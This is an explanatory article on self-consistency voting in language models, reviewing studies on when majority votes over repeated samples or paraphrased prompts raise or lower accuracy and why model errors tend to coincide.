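Self-consistency, the standard method, has the model answer the same prompt several times with a chain of thought and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that this raised arithmetic accuracy for all four models tested, and that 40 samples worked better than fewer. The idea is that correct solutions all end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

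The correct answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. In one invented question, the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and six wrong answers have 0.10 each. In another, the correct answer has 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.45, and two other wrong answers have 0.10 each. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the correct answer if the attempts are independent and the software breaks ties at random.

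| Number of votes | Correct answer 0.40, errors scattered | Correct answer 0.35, one wrong answer 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 36% |
| 40 | 99% | 24% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 13% |

With a single attempt, the model does almost equally well on both questions. More votes make the right answer more likely on one question and the wrong answer more likely on the other. Accuracy on that other question falls slowly because the wrong answer's lead is small, and someone who tried only five votes would not notice the decline.

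If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question, the effect of three votes has a simple formula, given in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026):

change in accuracy = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

Here q is the chance that a single attempt is right. At q = 0.8, voting over three attempts raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. At q = 0.4, it lowers accuracy by 4.8 points, though in the scattered case above it would raise accuracy by about 7 points at the same q.

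The same paper uses two attempts per question to put an upper limit on what more votes could add. If the two attempts nearly always agree, a vote can change few answers. On QNLI, a test of matching sentences to questions, the most accurate model gained at most 0.17 points from five votes.

### Finding the right answer and choosing it

A vote can only return an answer that at least one attempt produced. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) treats coverage (having the correct answer among the candidates) and selection (choosing it without knowing which one is correct) as separate problems. A method that improves coverage may not improve selection.

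Resampling one prompt draws every answer from the same probabilities, so an answer that is unlikely under that prompt stays unlikely. For example, a first token with a probability of 0.01 has about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten samples.

Branching, which Wang and Zhou studied in 2024, forces the model to begin with each of its most probable first tokens in turn. This tries first tokens that sampling would rarely pick, but it distorts a simple vote because each one counts equally, whatever its probability. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and its three most probable first tokens are "Canberra" (0.6), "Sydney" (0.2) and "It" (0.1). If the model continues "It" as "It is Sydney", Sydney wins the vote by two to one, although most sampled answers would have been Canberra. Weighting the votes by probability fixes this example, but it also restores the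 model's original preference. Sok and colleagues had the same difficulty when their search over 36 starts found many right answers but failed to select them.

Rewording a problem changes the probabilities themselves, so it can lead the model to a new answer. *Beyond Compression* (2026) reports results for mathematics problems in three paraphrases, with 16 attempts at each. Before its later training, Qwen 3 4B solved 53 percent of the problems under at least one paraphrase but only 26 percent under all three. After that training, the figures were 89 and 84 percent, so rewording made much less difference. Some of each gap is luck, since a problem gets 48 attempts across the three paraphrases but only 16 under each.

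### The effective number of votes

Eight answers from one model carry less information than eight independent opinions, because a question that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, expresses this as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

N is the number of attempts, and r is the correlation between the errors of two attempts. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both attempts are always right or wrong together. With r = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. More attempts cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

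For repeated attempts at one prompt, this correlation comes from differences between questions. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half. The average chance is 0.6, and the variance of the chances is 0.09. The correlation is 0.09 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.375, so eight attempts count as about 2.2 independent votes. The attempts on any single question are independent draws, but they are wrong together because they share the same probabilities, which a new random seed does not change.

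The formula measures how much random variation a vote removes, but it doesn't predict which answer will win. If a wrong answer is the most common one, as in the right-hand column of the table above, raising the effective number of votes makes that answer more likely to win.

### How often attempts share an error

Small models often repeat the same error across their answers to a hard question. Bahuguna (2026, *When Self-Consistency Backfires*) collected 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of the GPQA graduate-level science test. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer, compared with a single attempt, on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen 2.5 7B and 65.7 percent for Llama 3 8B.

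Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama. This is possible because the losses are smaller than the gains. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points on a question where the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one leads, but can raise it by up to 55 where the right answer leads with 0.45. Llama scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so Qwen's result is more informative.

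Bahuguna also looked at the probabilities Qwen gave each option letter as it wrote its answer. Even when that answer differed from the most common one, the letter Qwen wrote was typically hundreds of millions of times as likely as the next most likely letter, so the reasoning had apparently already settled the answer.

Reasoning makes a model wrong less often but makes its remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen 3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought, so that the same parameters served both conditions. The model answered each problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers would match:

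C = sum over wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong attempts and nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a. If four of six wrong attempts give the same answer and the other two each give a unique answer, C is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4.

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | Qwen 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
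| MATH-500 | Qwen 3 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | Qwen 3 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AIME | Qwen 3 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen 3 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The chance that two wrong answers match rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests. It also rose on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. This makes it less likely that the chance rose only because reasoning left the hardest problems unsolved, where wrong answers might match more often for some other reason.

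This did not make voting less useful overall. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. A shared error can win the vote on those problems. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four others on MATH-500. In both groups, going from one vote to eight removed about a quarter of the errors.

### Why wrong answers agree

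In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined sets of samples in which a wrong answer had won the vote. They used other sets of samples for the same question to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer. Then they simulated independent votes at those rates and checked how much of the real agreement the simulation reproduced.

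For five models with downloadable weights, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement on wrong answers, on both GPQA and AIME. Attempts can therefore agree on a wrong answer without any hidden link between them, if the model tends to give one particular wrong answer to that question, as in the second invented case. The simulation doesn't explain why the model tends to give that answer.

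For three GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA but only 59 to 78 percent on AIME. The data came from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), in which 53 students each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. Differences in prompt wording may explain the remaining agreement. If the most common wrong answer varies from prompt to prompt, preferences estimated from other students' prompts will miss some of that agreement. The tests of the open models used one fixed prompt, but they also differed in other ways.

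The students' results also show that agreement under one prompt can mean little. For GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA, the winning answer differed between two sets of samples for the same question 40 percent of the time. Even when at least 98 percent of one set agreed, the other set had a different winner 17 percent of the time. Chance is very unlikely to overturn a lead that large, so the cause must be something that differed between the sets, such as the prompt or perhaps the order of the options.

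### Do different prompts improve the vote?

If each wording has its own bias, spreading the votes over several wordings should help. A fair test keeps the total number of answers the same. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of drawing 40 solutions per mathematics problem: all from the original wording, all from one paraphrase, or five from each of eight paraphrases. GPT-3.5, the model being tested, also wrote the paraphrases.

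| Test | Original wording | One paraphrase | Eight paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| AQuA | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| MATH | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| MMLU mathematics | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% |

Voting across eight paraphrases scored 0.5 to 3.0 points higher than using the original wording. Each test had at most 300 problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Eight paraphrases beat one by 4.5 to 7.2 points, and this comparison isolates the effect of variety better because both conditions use paraphrases. The paraphrases were worse than the original on average, but the gain from variety was larger than that loss.

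Results on individual problems changed far more than the averages. On GSM8K, 11.7 percent of paraphrases raised the share of correct solutions by more than 25 points, and 13 percent lowered it by more than 25 points. For one problem, the share went from 5 to 100 percent.

Zhou and colleagues stress the gains on hard problems, which they define as those where at most half of the solutions generated from the original wording were correct. Some of that gain comes from the definition. A problem can count as hard because its original wording happens to be bad, and almost any other wording will then look better. With a single paraphrase, accuracy on the hard GSM8K problems rose from 24.5 to 27.7 percent even though accuracy on the whole test fell.

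There is less evidence from stronger models. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each set, with solved examples added to the prompts. With eight paraphrases, GPT-4 solved two more problems than with the original wording on both AQuA and MATH, four more on MMLU mathematics, and no more on GSM8K, where it already scored 98 percent. The paraphrasing method in that comparison had also used problems with known answers to find examples of helpful rewordings.

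Nitarach tested a different kind of variety, in the strategies that prompts suggest, and found no benefit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each of the 50 olympiad-level problems in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3). For some attempts, the prompt suggested another strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
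|---|---|
| Eight standard | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| Five standard, three with other strategies | 40 |
| Three standard, five with other strategies | 40 |
| Two standard, six with other strategies | 38 |

Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse. The scores do not support that either. Each mixture ran only once, and all three scored within one standard deviation of the average, which was 1.7 problems in the standard runs. A single run can be misleading. When a prompt told the model to write code first, it solved 41 problems on the first run, then 38 and 34. Using a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, made a much clearer difference, with an average of 31.

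The paper's explanation is that sampling at temperature 1 had already made the errors independent, which left nothing for varied prompts to improve. As evidence, Nitarach estimated the correlation between attempts separately for each problem. If v of N attempts are correct and p = v/N, the estimate is:

r = [ v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p² ] / (p(1 − p))

Substituting v = pN reduces the numerator to −p(1 − p) / (N − 1), so r is always −1/(N − 1). For eight attempts, r is −0.143 whether one or seven were right. The estimate depends only on the number of attempts, so it cannot explain why the mixtures failed to help. This problem does not affect the scores themselves.

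Poor selection probably accounted for more of the missed problems than a lack of variety did. According to the contest's organisers, at least one of 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. On average, the vote got about six fewer right. Eight attempts would include a right answer on fewer problems than 20 attempts would, so poor selection accounts for somewhat fewer than six.

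In proof checking, varied prompts clearly did better than repetition. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether proofs of olympiad problems were correct. Their method runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. One of the specialised prompts, for example, checks that every theorem's conditions hold. The method accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls approve it.

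Voting over answers to varied prompts beat 12 runs of the best single prompt for both Qwen 3.5 35B and gpt-oss-120b, even when the researchers chose the best voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. On a set of proofs called ProofBench, the varied prompts raised Qwen's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs) from 75.5 percent with one call to 85.2 percent.

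Differences between the two tasks could explain the conflict. An olympiad problem has many possible wrong answers, so errors can scatter even under one prompt, whereas a proof checker has only two verdicts, so all its errors on a given proof are the same. The smaller models also tended to accept flawed proofs, and a stricter prompt can counteract that bias. But no single prompt was enough. In an earlier step, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs using 12 error-hunting prompts together, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone.

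Naik and colleagues also chose their prompts carefully. An automated search tried many combinations on 200 proofs with known verdicts, and the researchers used 400 more to pick the final set. Nitarach's alternative strategies were not selected this way and mostly scored below the standard prompt when used alone. A developer with labelled examples can look for prompts whose errors differ, but simply paraphrasing a question doesn't ensure that they will.

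### When disagreement is a useful warning

A vote can return the wrong answer and still show that the answer is doubtful. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrases, translations and reordered options, with three versions of each alteration. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

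When consistency was below 0.8, 34 percent of the answers were wrong, compared with 6 percent when it was higher. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to check an answer. But almost 90 percent of the cases were in the consistent group, so that group still contained 60 percent of all errors. In more than three quarters of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

Asking a second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were unrelated. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Some overlap is inevitable because some questions are hard for both models.

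Agreement among samples is a weaker sign of a correct answer on harder questions. Ding found that at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of the GPQA cases, and that the answer they agreed on was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. For GPT-4.1 mini with a chain of thought, the corresponding error rate was 28 percent. In Bahuguna's tests, Llama 3 8B was slightly less accurate on the questions where its samples agreed most than on those where they agreed least. Using agreement to decide when to vote barely changed accuracy for either of Bahuguna's models.

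In *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) collected six or 12 answers per multiple-choice question from four open models, using different mixtures of wordings and repeated samples. More wordings produced more disagreement. When the answers to a question disagreed, the vote was right only 45 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the model, which was 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points better than an average single answer. Accuracy rose another one or two points when the method also considered how similar the model's internal vectors were across the attempts that gave the same answer.

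Disagreement among answers can also show which questions are worth more computation. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) describes a system that takes 32 samples per question and continues only if the vote is close. It stopped after the first 32 on 613 of 1,000 questions and averaged 63 samples per question overall.

Asking a question in a second wording can expose a problem that more samples of the first wording would hide. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten under one wording, but "Canberra" eight times out of ten under another. If the remaining answers name the other city, the combined vote is 11 to 9 for Sydney, which is wrong. Someone who used only the first wording would have seen 90 percent agreement and had no reason to look the answer up.
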